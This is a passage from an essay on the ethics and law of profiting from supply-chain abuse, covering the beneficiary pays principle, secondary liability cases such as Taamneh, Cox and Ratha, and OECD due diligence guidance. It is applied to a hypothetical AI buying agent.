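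According to Dzah, Miller had extended his list to six considerations by 2007, adding benefit and what he calls outcome responsibility, and thought we should weigh all six equally. The list is sensible, but it gives little help when the considerations conflict, as they do here.

What a company has to do also depends on how it was involved. Malmqvist and Szigeti think the exacting son should give up the money and, quite plausibly, pass it to the woman. The son at home must do more. He should admit that he acted together with his father, apologise for what they did and help his father put it right, since people who cooperated in exploiting someone can normally cooperate in making amends. The software company and the lender, for example, could use the records that let them find 5,000 frightened patients to find the same patients again and send each of them $180.

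### Must a blameless company give up its gain?

It is harder to say whether the retailer should return the $600,000 from the first two orders, because nobody there was at fault. The main argument for returning it is the beneficiary pays principle, the view that gaining from a wrong can by itself create a duty to its victims.

In *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, Butt defends the principle with a story. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour returns from holiday and is delighted. He had meant to order a peacock from the same gardener at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. When the doorbell rings, he answers it with £1,000 in an envelope, expecting the gardener, but finds the woman.

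Butt thinks the neighbour should give her the envelope, though he reports that audiences are sharply divided. He argues that although the neighbour couldn't avoid receiving the benefit, he can choose whether to keep it. If the neighbour agrees that the swap was wrong and should never have happened, and can undo its effects without ending up worse off than if it hadn't, then refusing to do so is inconsistent. The retailer is in a similar position. It had been paying $10, and if it would have accepted an honest price of $9.20, handing over $1.20 a unit leaves it exactly as well off as it would have been at that price.

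Opponents say people should acquire special duties only through what they choose to do. David Hume made this objection when a contractor billed him for repairs to his house that he had never agreed to. If he had to pay, he argued, tradesmen could repair any house in Edinburgh and send the owner a bill. Butt accepts that courts should be wary of enforcing such debts, partly because outsiders can't tell how much a person values a benefit, but he thinks a moral duty can exist without being enforceable. A retailer's benefit is also much easier to value, because it is a sum of money in its accounts.

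Other duties can also arise without fault. For example, the owner of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm it causes even if the owner was careful. Couto argues that anyone who accepts this kind of strict liability because the owner is causally linked to the harm has at least a strong initial reason to accept the beneficiary pays principle too.

Some philosophers accept only a narrower principle. Thomas Pogge had argued that profiting from the unjust impoverishment of others breaches the same strict duty as contributing to it. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and Benefiting*, doubted that benefiting could play the role Pogge gave it. Barry and Wiens (2014) think the gain matters when keeping it helps to sustain the victim's harm. That could well be true of keeping wages that indebted workers need to pay off a recruiter. Haydar and Øverland (2014), in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting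 from Injustice*, argue that a strong duty arises only if some further factor is present, such as interference in a fair competition for a job. If one country invades another and wrecks its oil industry, and a third country's oil income rises as a result, they don't think the third country owes the invaded country any special help.

Knight (2013) raises the most searching objection in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*. He suspects that examples like the hedge persuade us because one person has had good luck and another bad luck, neither by choice. To test this, he adds two characters. Bystander is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but through luck that harmed nobody. Unfortunate is exactly as badly off as the victim, but through natural causes. If luck is what matters, Bystander should share the cost and Unfortunate should share the help. Suppose the victim and Unfortunate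 each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the wrong. The beneficiary pays principle would give that whole gain to the victim, leaving the victim with $20,000 and Unfortunate with $10,000. Knight thinks $15,000 each would be fairer.

In the retailer example, Bystander might be a competitor that saved $1.2 million because shipping became cheaper, and Unfortunate might be people in the next town ruined by a flood. In *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, Duus-Otterström (2017) replies that luck and wrongdoing raise separate questions of justice. We can want to help the flood victims and still have a further reason to send the retailer's gain to the workers, because they would have had the money if nobody had wronged them. He calls this weak restitution and mentions underpaid sweatshop workers as an example. He allows that the reason may be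 modest, perhaps only enough to break a tie between people in equal need.

Both seem partly right. If consumers in rich countries enjoy cheap goods because of a long and complicated history of injustice, it is hard to say whose money they hold, and Knight's preference for helping everyone in need becomes attractive. But the workers earned this $1.2 million and the supplier kept it from them, so they have a claim to it that the flood victims don't, however badly off those victims are.

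### How much of the $2 million?

Of the retailer's $2 million, $800,000 came from better machines and less waste, and the workers never lost it. Making the retailer give up that part as well, as a critic might want, would be a penalty, which needs some fault to justify it.

Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, hold that an innocent beneficiary should give up what it gained from the wrong and need not pay more. That appears to mean $1.2 million, but it depends on how we measure a gain. Duus-Otterström describes two ways. We can compare the retailer's position with what it would otherwise have been, or we can ask what the injustice produced that ended up in its hands. The results differ if the agent had also found an honest supplier:

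| Best price from another, honest supplier | Gain compared with what the retailer would otherwise have paid | Withheld wages that reached the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9.20 or more | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $9.00 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| $8.50 | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| $8.00 | nothing | $1.2 million |

The comparison in the middle column has the awkward result that the easier it was to buy honestly, the less the retailer owes. But the right-hand column can be unfair to an innocent company. A company that would have bought at $9 and now has to hand over $1.2 million has in effect paid $9.20, and is $200,000 worse off than if the supplier had never wronged anybody. Butt's version of the principle rules out that loss. It may be fairest to use the middle column for a retailer that had no reason to know of the wrong, and the right-hand column for one that did.

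The limit also matters if the supplier keeps part of the withheld pay. Suppose it passes on only 80 cents of the $1.20 and charges $8.40. The workers have still lost $1.2 million, but the retailer has gained only $800,000 from the abuse. An innocent retailer owes no more than that. The supplier owes the rest, and if it is bankrupt, Goodin and Barry suggest spreading the cost across the public, as criminal injuries schemes do. If the retailer knew about the abuse, the limit no longer applies, because people complicit in a wrong are the next after the wrongdoer who must compensate the victims in full.

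The retailer may no longer have all the money. If it cut its shop price by 40 cents a unit before it heard about the abuse, $400,000 of the $1.2 million went to its customers. Goodin and Barry accept that repayment can disrupt an innocent person's life so much that the harm exceeds the original gain, and they treat this as grounds for paying less. A large retailer could argue this about the $400,000, but the argument would not be very convincing if the lower price brought in new customers. The model company might also hold part of the gain. If it charges 10% of whatever its agent saves, it has received $120,000 of the withheld wages.

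Goodin and Barry suggest that if a company only suspects abuse, it should give up a share of its benefit in proportion to the probability that the abuse occurred. A retailer that thought there was a 60% chance of withheld pay would give up 60% of $1.2 million, or $720,000. Goodin and Barry also say that beneficiaries should take all reasonable steps to find out the truth. If a $50,000 investigation would probably show whether pay was withheld, the retailer should investigate instead of paying the $720,000.

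The lender cannot use the innocent beneficiary's limit for its extra $900,000, because it did wrong in charging that money. Its ordinary profit is harder to judge. Suppose it makes $100 on a normal loan, and so another $500,000 from people who borrowed to pay bills they did not owe. Goodin and Barry don't require people to give up gains that are only incidental to a wrong. If a man enters a bar to escape the smoke after an attack on a building and meets a future business partner there, he can keep the fortune they make, because nothing the victims lost has passed to him. But the lender's $500,000 came from the victims because of the false bills. Once the lender learns that the bills were false, it has a reason to return that money too.

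### Who should receive the money

The retailer should give the money to the workers, but it has to be careful how. If it starts paying the supplier $9.20, it may only enrich the company that withheld the wages. Donating the money to a general charity would give up the gain without repairing the loss, and Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that these are two separate acts. Even money that reaches the workers may go straight to the recruiter while they are still in debt.

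Often nobody will know which workers made which retailer's goods. Goodin and Barry discuss a similar case, in which ten students got into Harvard because their parents paid bribes, ten applicants lost their places as a result, and no one can tell which student displaced which applicant. They propose that the students pool what they owe and divide it among the applicants. Fifty retailers that bought from the same supplier could do the same for its workers.

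Sometimes the workers will have gone home and cannot be traced. Butt's principle then requires nothing of the retailer, because giving up the gain would not reduce the harm. Goodin and Barry think the retailer should give it up anyway, just as the law confiscates the proceeds of crime when there is no victim left to repay. They suggest that surplus money might go towards preventing similar wrongs. Their view has a practical advantage, because under Butt's a retailer would be better off financially if its supplier kept poor records of whom it employed.

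### Young's forward-looking alternative

Even if every worker got her back pay, the recruiter would go on selling jobs on credit, and people with no better option would go on buying them. Iris Marion Young thought that a concern with liability tends to distract people from this. Aragon and Jaggar set out her three reasons for thinking that liability suits structural injustice badly. First, it is often impossible to trace one person's contribution to a particular harm, and most contributions are tiny. Second, many contributors don't intend the result. Third, even those who know about it often have no realistic alternative.

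Young proposed instead that everyone who takes part in the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to join with others in changing them. She called this the social connection model. This responsibility carries no blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the processes, the privileges they get from them, their interest in changing them and their ability to act with others. The workers share this responsibility too, since they have the greatest interest in change.

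On Young's account, the model company may have to do the most, even if it gained nothing from the withheld wages, because it can affect far more orders by changing its agent's default settings than any customer or shareholder could. The fifty retailers that buy from this supplier could also agree to pay for full wages and insist on proof that workers received them, so that none lost out to the others.

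Young's reasons for setting liability aside apply less well to the retailer. Its contribution is a documented order for a million units. It could have paid $9.20 and still saved money, and after the charity's report it can't claim it didn't know. Young never wanted to excuse people who commit specific wrongs, so the retailer can owe the workers $1.2 million and also share responsibility for ending recruitment debt.

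Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* that a responsibility without blame is too easy to ignore. She argues that people who fail to take up such a responsibility today will be open to blame for it tomorrow. Malmqvist and Szigeti object that Young does not systematically distinguish the ways in which outsiders can be involved, so the exacting son and the fortunate son could end up with much the same task. Aragon and Jaggar would keep most of her account but base the responsibility on complicity in the structures people help to reproduce.

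Sharma's master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (2025), applies the dispute to the companies that build AI. It draws on the political theorist Maeve McKeown, who distinguishes structural injustices that powerful actors could foresee and avoid from those they deliberately maintain because they profit. Sharma puts mining for AI hardware in the first group and the exploitation of labour for AI in the second. The thesis argues that ordinary individuals have a political responsibility to help bring about structural change, but that the multinational companies at the end of the supply chain are morally responsible, because they have the power to maintain or disrupt the structures behind these injustices. The argument is more convincing for a company that sets the terms on which its contractors hire than for one that buys finished chips through several intermediaries. It also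 applies before any customer uses the agent. If a company set very low rates for the data labellers whose work trained its model, and they accepted because their country's economy had collapsed, it treated them much as the man treated his housekeeper and may owe them something itself.

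## When courts hold a helper or buyer liable for another's abuse

A retailer can morally owe money to underpaid workers even if no court would order it to pay. The obvious party for the workers to sue is the supplier. If the supplier is bankrupt, or its country's courts are useless, the workers need a rule that makes the retailer liable for what the supplier did. Lawyers call this secondary liability, which covers helping, encouraging or joining in a wrong that someone else commits. Many of the important recent cases are American, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided four of them in favour of the company accused of helping.

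### What a claim against a helper has to show

In 1980 a burglar named Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had come home and interrupted him. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, wasn't there, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen silver and antiques. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held her liable for the killing. It reasoned that she must have known he was getting the goods through some kind of crime, and that violence was a foreseeable result.

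The D.C. Circuit's *John Doe 1 v. Apple Inc* (2024) restates the test from Hamilton's case. The person who receives the help must commit a wrongful act that injures someone. The helper must be generally aware, while helping, of playing a part in something unlawful, and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrongful act. Victims who sue in a US federal court must also show that their own injury is fairly traceable to the defendant.

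In the buying agent's case, the wrong is the withholding of pay and the help is the retailer's order. The workers can trace their injury to the retailer if they can show that it bought from the factory where they worked. The retailer's best defence is its state of mind, because at first it sees only a price. Hamilton, by contrast, saw enough of Welch's business to realise that something was wrong with it, though she didn't know about the killing.

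### Help that is open to everyone

The first of the four Supreme Court cases, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), arose after an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described aiding and abetting as consciously, voluntarily and culpably taking part in another's wrongdoing, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the defendant must have helped with the specific wrong, here the attack itself, rather than only given an organisation general support.

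Courts use six factors to decide whether help was knowing and substantial. The Federalist Society lists them as the nature of the act, the amount of help, the defendant's presence, relation to the wrongdoer and state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, notes that the less help a defendant gave, the more it must have known to be liable. If a retailer placed growing orders for a year, the amount and duration of its help would count against it. The factors of presence and relation to the supplier would count against it less, as long as it was an ordinary customer.

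The platforms' recommendation systems had shown Islamic State videos to users who were likely to watch them. The Court didn't count this as active help, because the systems appeared to match any content with whoever was likely to want it. A retailer could make the same argument about an agent that chooses suppliers only by price. But anyone could open a Twitter account, and the Islamic State was one user among billions, whereas the buying agent picks one supplier and sends it money. And although the agent doesn't select for abuse directly, abuse helps produce the low price it selects for.

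In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that others commit with their products, but not if the maker knowingly broke the law on gun sales, for example by aiding a dealer's illegal sales. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling to those dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and failing to police dealers does not count as helping them.

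An ordinary seller can be liable if it knows about a buyer's abuse and encourages it. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold one small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company had encouraged the orders, and their size was itself evidence that it knew what he was doing. An abnormally low price could be similar evidence against the retailer, once someone there has compared the $8 price with the $9.20 that even a very efficient factory would have to charge.

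Cox v. Sony (March 2026) narrowed secondary liability further, at least in copyright. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company notified Cox, an internet provider, of more than 160,000 apparent copyright infringements by its customers. Music companies argued that Cox had done too little in response, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court (2026) ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement and that the Court's precedents had never treated knowledge alone as enough to prove intent.

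A provider is now liable for a user's infringement only if it encouraged infringement through specific acts or offered a service with no substantial or commercially significant use other than infringement (Supreme Court, 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), seven justices joined the opinion. The other two, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep aiding and abetting as a further basis for liability. Sotomayor complained that the majority "unnecessarily limits secondary liability" (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the Court seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

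Cox is a copyright decision, so it wouldn't bind a court hearing the workers' claim, but a retailer's lawyers would certainly cite it. Under a similar rule, the retailer could read a charity's report that the supplier was withholding pay, place another order and still not be liable, because it had not urged the supplier to withhold pay.

### Cisco and the victims of foreign abuse

The companies that won those three cases mostly served a broad public. The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) alleged much more deliberate help. They belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999. According to their complaint, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system for tracking the movement's members but lacked engineers who could build one. Cisco allegedly pledged to serve the campaign against Falun Gong and advertised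 its products in China as useful for it. Its engineers in California then allegedly built a system that could identify individual members from their internet use, and officials allegedly used the results to find and torture them.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring claims in federal court over violations of international law. Since 1980 victims of torture and forced labour had used it against officials and, later, companies. On 23 June 2026 six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, reasoning that this is Congress's job and that these suits nearly always affect foreign policy. Without a right to sue a torturer under the statute, victims also cannot use it to sue anyone who helped.

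One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that the Act doesn't cover aiding and abetting because the text never mentions it. Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but not that Congress has to use particular words. Only Sotomayor would have allowed the claim. She argued that someone who equips a torture chamber, or supplies information that lets the torturer exploit a victim's weaknesses, has subjected the victim to torture in any ordinary sense.

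Kagan and Jackson joined Sotomayor's dissent on the older statute. She accused the majority of overruling, without admitting it, a 2004 decision that had left room for a few new claims. She answered the foreign-policy argument by pointing out that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that the suit was against an American company over work done largely in the United States. She also argued that such claims had not flooded the courts, citing a study that found 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. The majority answered that a court would still have to examine what a foreign government had done, and that other branches of government could provide a remedy.

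No court has decided whether the allegations against Cisco, which has denied wrongdoing, are true. The plaintiffs sued in 2011 and the trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, so the higher courts assumed that the complaint was true. The Supreme Court also didn't decide whether a helper must want an international crime to succeed or only know about it, because the plaintiffs had no right to sue either way.

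Forced labour was among the wrongs in the Cisco complaint, and the buying agent's workers could no longer sue over it under the 1789 statute. They could try state law, since many states allow compensation for aiding and abetting, although a court might apply the law of the workers' own country instead. Otherwise they need a federal statute that expressly covers people who help with abuse or benefit from it.

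### Benefiting from a "venture"

The US trafficking law, section 1595 of title 18 of the US Code, lets victims sue the people who trafficked them or forced them to work. In 2008 Congress extended it to anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that they "knew or should have known" had broken the trafficking laws. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does the TVPRA Apply Extraterritorially?* notes that victims have ten years to sue. Since 2023 the section has also expressly covered people who try to benefit and fail.

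The phrase "should have known" makes this provision much more useful to the workers than ordinary aiding and abetting, because a company can be liable if a reasonable company would have found out about the abuse, even if its own managers never did.

The workers would first have to prove forced labour, not just unpaid wages. Under federal law, forced labour includes work obtained through threats of financial harm, if the harm is serious enough to make a reasonable person in the same circumstances keep working. A supplier that knows its workers owe money to a recruiter and tells them they will lose their back pay if they quit may well meet that definition, while one that merely pays less than it promised may not.

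The D.C. Circuit considered what "participation in a venture" means in a suit against Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. The plaintiffs were former child miners from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or their representatives. Some of the miners had died or been paralysed in accidents while digging for cobalt, a metal used in batteries. The plaintiffs alleged that hunger and debt had forced the miners to work, that companies in the five firms' supply chain owned the mines, and that the five firms knew about the forced labour.

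The court accepted that the miners could trace their injuries to the five firms but still dismissed the case. It defined participation in a venture as taking part in a risky undertaking with a prospect of gain. The firms owned no share of their suppliers and didn't share the suppliers' profits or risks. They were customers, and "purchasing a commodity, without more" did not make them participants. The court contrasted the firms with motel owners in an earlier case who had worked with a trafficker before, rented him a room, and demanded more money after his abuse of a young woman had become obvious.

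The miners argued that the firms could have forced the mines to change, but the court found no evidence of control beyond the power to stop buying. It left open whether a buyer with enough market power might count as a participant, because the complaint did not show how much of each supplier's cobalt the firms bought. A retailer that buys 90% of one factory's output is therefore less clearly protected by this ruling than one of fifty customers.

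The miners had also asked for an order to stop the abuse. The court refused to consider one, partly because other buyers might take the cobalt if these five firms left. But the defence that someone else would have bought the cobalt anyway didn't stop the miners from seeking compensation for past abuse.

### Tracing the goods to the victim

In the D.C. Circuit's *Coubaly v. Cargill Incorporated* (2025), eight men from Mali sued seven cocoa importers, including Cargill, Nestlé and Mars. They said that traffickers had taken them to Côte d'Ivoire as children and that they had been made to work on small, remote farms. Issouf Coubaly worked on one for five years without pay. The miners could at least name the mines where they had worked and trace the cobalt from there to the firms, but these men could not do the same for the cocoa.

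The men alleged that some of the farms were in areas that mainly supplied certain importers. They also alleged that the seven importers together bought about 70% of the country's cocoa, so each man had more likely than not harvested cocoa for at least one of them. The court held that this didn't connect any importer to any of the farms. The importers' shares averaged only 10% each, so any given importer was unlikely to have bought the cocoa that a particular man harvested. The men tried to avoid this problem by treating all seven as members of a single venture, but the court found that they had not even explained clearly who belonged to it.

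The men would have had standing to sue if they had plausibly alleged that their farms supplied the importers, even through intermediaries, without tracing individual beans. This is difficult because the victims of a long supply chain usually know where they worked but not where the goods went, and the companies may not know either. The buying agent's workers are better placed because they worked in a factory that sold directly to the retailer.

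### A closer relationship in the Ninth Circuit

The importer in the Ninth Circuit's *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources, LLC* (2026) had a much closer relationship with its supplier. Seven Cambodian villagers said the Thai seafood factories where they worked paid them less than promised and would not return their passports until they paid recruitment fees. The owner of Phatthana, one of the factory companies, had founded Rubicon to sell seafood in the United States. Rubicon handled marketing and shipping, visited the factory to prepare it for audits, and advertised that it controlled "every aspect of production".

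Rubicon had also received warnings. In October 2011 Walmart refused a shipment of shrimp over working conditions. In early 2012 one of the workers told a newspaper about the forced labour, and Rubicon's managers passed the articles round. Rubicon briefly stopped trying to sell shrimp to Walmart but resumed in July. It never managed to sell Phatthana's shrimp in the United States during the relevant period. In 2022 a panel of the court rejected the workers' claim because the law then seemed to require an actual benefit.

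Congress changed the wording within months. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held by six votes to five that the change also applied to earlier conduct. It also corrected the trial judge on two other points, ruling that a company can take part in a venture without operating or managing it, and that a jury could find that Rubicon should have known about the abuse as early as Walmart's refusal. Four of the dissenting judges thought the majority should not have addressed those two points. The court sent the case back to the trial court without finding Rubicon liable.

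The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states unless the Supreme Court overturns it. In July, Rubicon Resources (2026) asked the justices to review it (No. 26-105). The plaintiffs in *Akhmad v Bumble Bee* (2026), a suit against an American seafood company, have cited the ruling. A trial court in San Diego had already decided that their trafficking claims could cover conduct abroad and that they had plausibly alleged the necessary state of mind.

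The Ratha and Apple decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts took their definition of participation from the dictionary, and neither required the defendant to run the venture. Rubicon did much more than buy shrimp, and the Ninth Circuit did not hold that buying alone would have been enough. It remains unclear how much a company must do beyond buying to count as a participant.

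It is also unclear whether inspecting a supplier makes a buyer more of a participant. The Ninth Circuit mentioned Rubicon's factory visits among the facts, but when it discussed participation, it singled out only the company's claim to control production. The D.C. Circuit held that an audit of one of Apple's cobalt suppliers did not show that Apple controlled anything. A retailer that kept away from its suppliers' factories, as a cautious lawyer might still advise, would be taking a risk, because the statute covers what a company should have known. It would also leave the workers worse off.

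### When a software company joins in

In G.G. v. Salesforce (2023), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, let a trafficking victim's claim against a software company go forward. G.G. was 13 when a trafficker advertised her on Backpage.com, which carried advertisements for prostitution. She sued Salesforce, which had supplied Backpage with customer-management software. As the D.C. Circuit describes the case, Salesforce allegedly gave Backpage direct support and specific business advice over a continuing relationship, and helped it to grow when its business depended on widespread trafficking offences. The Seventh Circuit did not require G.G. to show that Salesforce had known about her in particular.

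The company whose model runs the buying agent is further removed from the abuse, because its customer is the retailer, not the supplier. If the supplier used the model, and the company's engineers helped it plan shifts around workers who could not afford to leave, the company's position would be much like Salesforce's, because the engineers would learn how the supplier made its money.

An AI model can also adapt its work to each customer without an engineer's help, so the supplier could ask it for a shift plan and get one as specific as a consultant's. This might count as substantial help, but it wouldn't by itself show that anyone at the model company knew about the workers or wanted the supplier to succeed. After Taamneh, a court would probably compare the company with a platform that serves everyone, at least until someone sent it a specific warning.

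### Knowledge or purpose

Criminal courts that try war crimes and crimes against humanity have also disagreed about a helper's state of mind. Under the knowledge test, a helper is liable if it knew its assistance would contribute to the crime. A British military court convicted Bruno Tesch in 1946 because his company had supplied poison gas to concentration camps and he knew what it was used for. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a knowledge test too, and required the help to have had a substantial effect on the crime. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court appears to require more than knowledge. Its main provision on helpers covers those who act "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a supplier interested only in being paid could deny having that purpose.

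French courts have had to choose between these approaches in a case against the cement company Lafarge. The company allegedly paid millions of euros to armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State, to keep a factory open in 2013 and 2014. In 2019 an appeals court in Paris dropped a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity. France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2021. It held that a helper can be complicit without sharing the aims of the people committing the crimes, if it knows what they are doing and its help makes the crimes easier. On this view, Lafarge's wish to go on selling cement was no defence. In January 2024 the same court again let the charge stand. Neither ruling decided whether the company was guilty.

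Under a purpose test, an optimizer's owner would almost always escape liability, because the owner wants cheap goods or more income, not the abuse itself. A knowledge test covers an owner who learns of the abuse and carries on. Morally, that owner is much like the exacting son.

### The buying agent under each test

Take again the retailer's four equal orders, with no reason for suspicion until the charity's report arrives after the second, and suppose that the workers can prove forced labour. The likely results are:

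| Test | First two orders | Later orders, if staff have read the report | Later orders, if only the agent has read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aiding and abetting (Taamneh) | Not liable | Doubtful, because the retailer knows but only buys | Weaker, unless the agent's information counts as knowledge |
| Intent (Cox) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Trafficking statute (D.C. Circuit) | Not liable | Not liable for buying alone | Not liable for buying alone |
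| Trafficking statute (Ninth Circuit) | Not liable | Possibly liable, if it does more than buy | Possibly liable, because it should have known |
| International crime, knowledge test | Not met | Met | Unclear |
| International crime, purpose test | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The last two rows cover only the state of mind. Withholding pay at one factory would almost never be a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

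The agent could change the results in the fourth row by itself. To get a lower price, it might share sales forecasts with the supplier, suggest savings on the production line, and arrange the shipping. Like Rubicon's work on marketing and shipping, these steps would go beyond ordinary buying. They would count as the retailer's conduct, as the order does, so the retailer might become a participant in the venture without any manager deciding on a closer relationship.

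### Whose knowledge counts when only the software has read the warning

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a purchasing manager reads the charity's report, the retailer counts as knowing about it, even if she never tells her boss. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston went further and let a jury add together what several employees of a bank knew. Under that approach, if one employee knew that $8 was too low and another knew about the recruitment debts, the retailer could count as knowing both.

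It is unclear whether an AI agent should count as one of these employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the retailer has the report but doesn't know its contents. California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence doesn't change this, because the ban concerns who caused the harm, not what the company knew.

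In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), a fault on a trading platform led one firm's program to sell a cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price. The platform reversed the trades and argued that the firm must have known they were a mistake. Nobody at the firm had known about the trades as they happened, so Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer had known and expected when he wrote the program. What he had foreseen didn't amount to knowingly taking advantage of someone's mistake, so the firm won.

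That program followed fixed rules, so its author had in effect made each decision in advance. But when an agent reads the news and decides which suppliers to trust, the people who set it up may never have thought about charity reports. If only their state of mind mattered, the retailer would know less as it handed more work to the agent.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), someone who believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it can count as knowing it. This would cover a manager who expects an AI agent to find abuse at cheap suppliers and tells it not to report what it finds, but not a manager who asked for the lowest price and gave the matter no more thought.

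The trafficking statute avoids most of this difficulty, because a court only has to decide whether a reasonable retailer would have found out, not whether the agent's information counts as the retailer's knowledge. A retailer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known something its own software had read, interpreted and stored.

A retailer can fairly object to being treated as knowing everything its agent reads, because the agent reads more than any person could. But the agent can also sort what it reads. If it follows 1,000 suppliers and finds one credible report of serious abuse about 2% of them in a year, one employee could read all 20 reports in a day. The objection would be stronger if the agent produced thousands of false alarms, or if the only warning were a vague complaint in a language that nobody at the company had asked it to monitor.

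Under the other tests, a warning may not be enough to establish liability even when people have certainly read it. Cox's staff had the infringement notices, and Cox still won. So attributing the agent's information to the retailer matters most where knowledge or negligence is enough for liability, and very little where the law requires intent.

The agent's records could also help the workers by showing which factory filled each order and when the agent read the report. But plaintiffs in US courts can usually demand such records only after their claim survives a motion to dismiss, and the men who sued the cocoa importers lost at that stage.

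## What supply-chain due diligence asks of AI companies and their customers

Lawsuits like those over cobalt and seafood begin after people have been hurt, and the victims have to show which buyer was involved and what it knew. Due diligence rules apply earlier. Under them, a company should look for abuse in its supply chain, act on what it finds and account for what it did. A retailer that never knew its supplier's workers owed recruitment debts still has to explain why it didn't look.

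### Cause, contribute or directly linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask governments to enforce laws that make companies respect human rights. They also set expectations for companies themselves, which depend on how a company is involved in a harm. Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and a consultancy, set out the duties attached to each degree of involvement:

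| Involvement | The company's own conduct | Influence over others | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | | Repair it |
| Contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution | Use or seek leverage to reduce what remains | Repair it to the extent of its contribution |
| Directly linked to the harm | | Use or seek leverage to reduce it | None expected |

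Leverage is the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A large customer has some because it can offer more orders or withdraw them.

The supplier causes the harm to its workers. The retailer is at first directly linked to that harm through the goods it buys. The lender causes the overcharging by itself, so it should stop and give back the $900,000. But it has no duty over the false bills under the three-part scheme, because a direct link has to run through a business relationship and the lender has none with the hospital.

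The distinction between being linked to a harm and contributing to it matters most to the retailer, because the duty to repair harm begins with contribution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the same three degrees in its standards. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, explains that a company contributes to a harm if its activities combine with another's to cause it, or if they enable or encourage someone else to cause it, though minor or trivial contributions don't count.

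In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag those who often complain about their employer. A customer with a record of illegal union busting uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to this harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. If a university had asked for the same software to study productivity and then secretly monitored its own staff, the seller would not have contributed.

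By this reasoning, the company whose model runs the buying agent probably doesn't contribute to the withheld pay, since cutting costs is a normal use and the retailer has no history of abuse. The lender's software company would contribute if it built the feature that times offers to coincide with a debt collector's first call.

A company linked to a harm can also come to contribute to it by failing to act. In another OECD scenario, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys images from a firm whose workers label graphic pictures without any mental health support. At first, the developer is only linked to the workers' distress. If it keeps buying and takes no steps to reduce the risk, it may over time come to contribute to that distress.

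The retailer's four orders follow that pattern. When it places the first two, it is linked and should use its leverage. If it reads the charity's report and places the last two without asking the supplier to change anything, its claim to be only linked is much weaker, and it might have to make up part of the $600,000 withheld on those orders. A retailer that buys 2% of the factory's output could still argue that its contribution was trivial, because the guidance sets no percentage threshold.

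None of the three degrees depends on profit. A retailer that is only linked to the harm may keep the $1.2 million, though under the beneficiary pays principle it would have to return the money. The standards are based on what a company did and could influence, so they are better at preventing future harm than at dealing with the proceeds of past harm.

### Six steps for suppliers, developers and users

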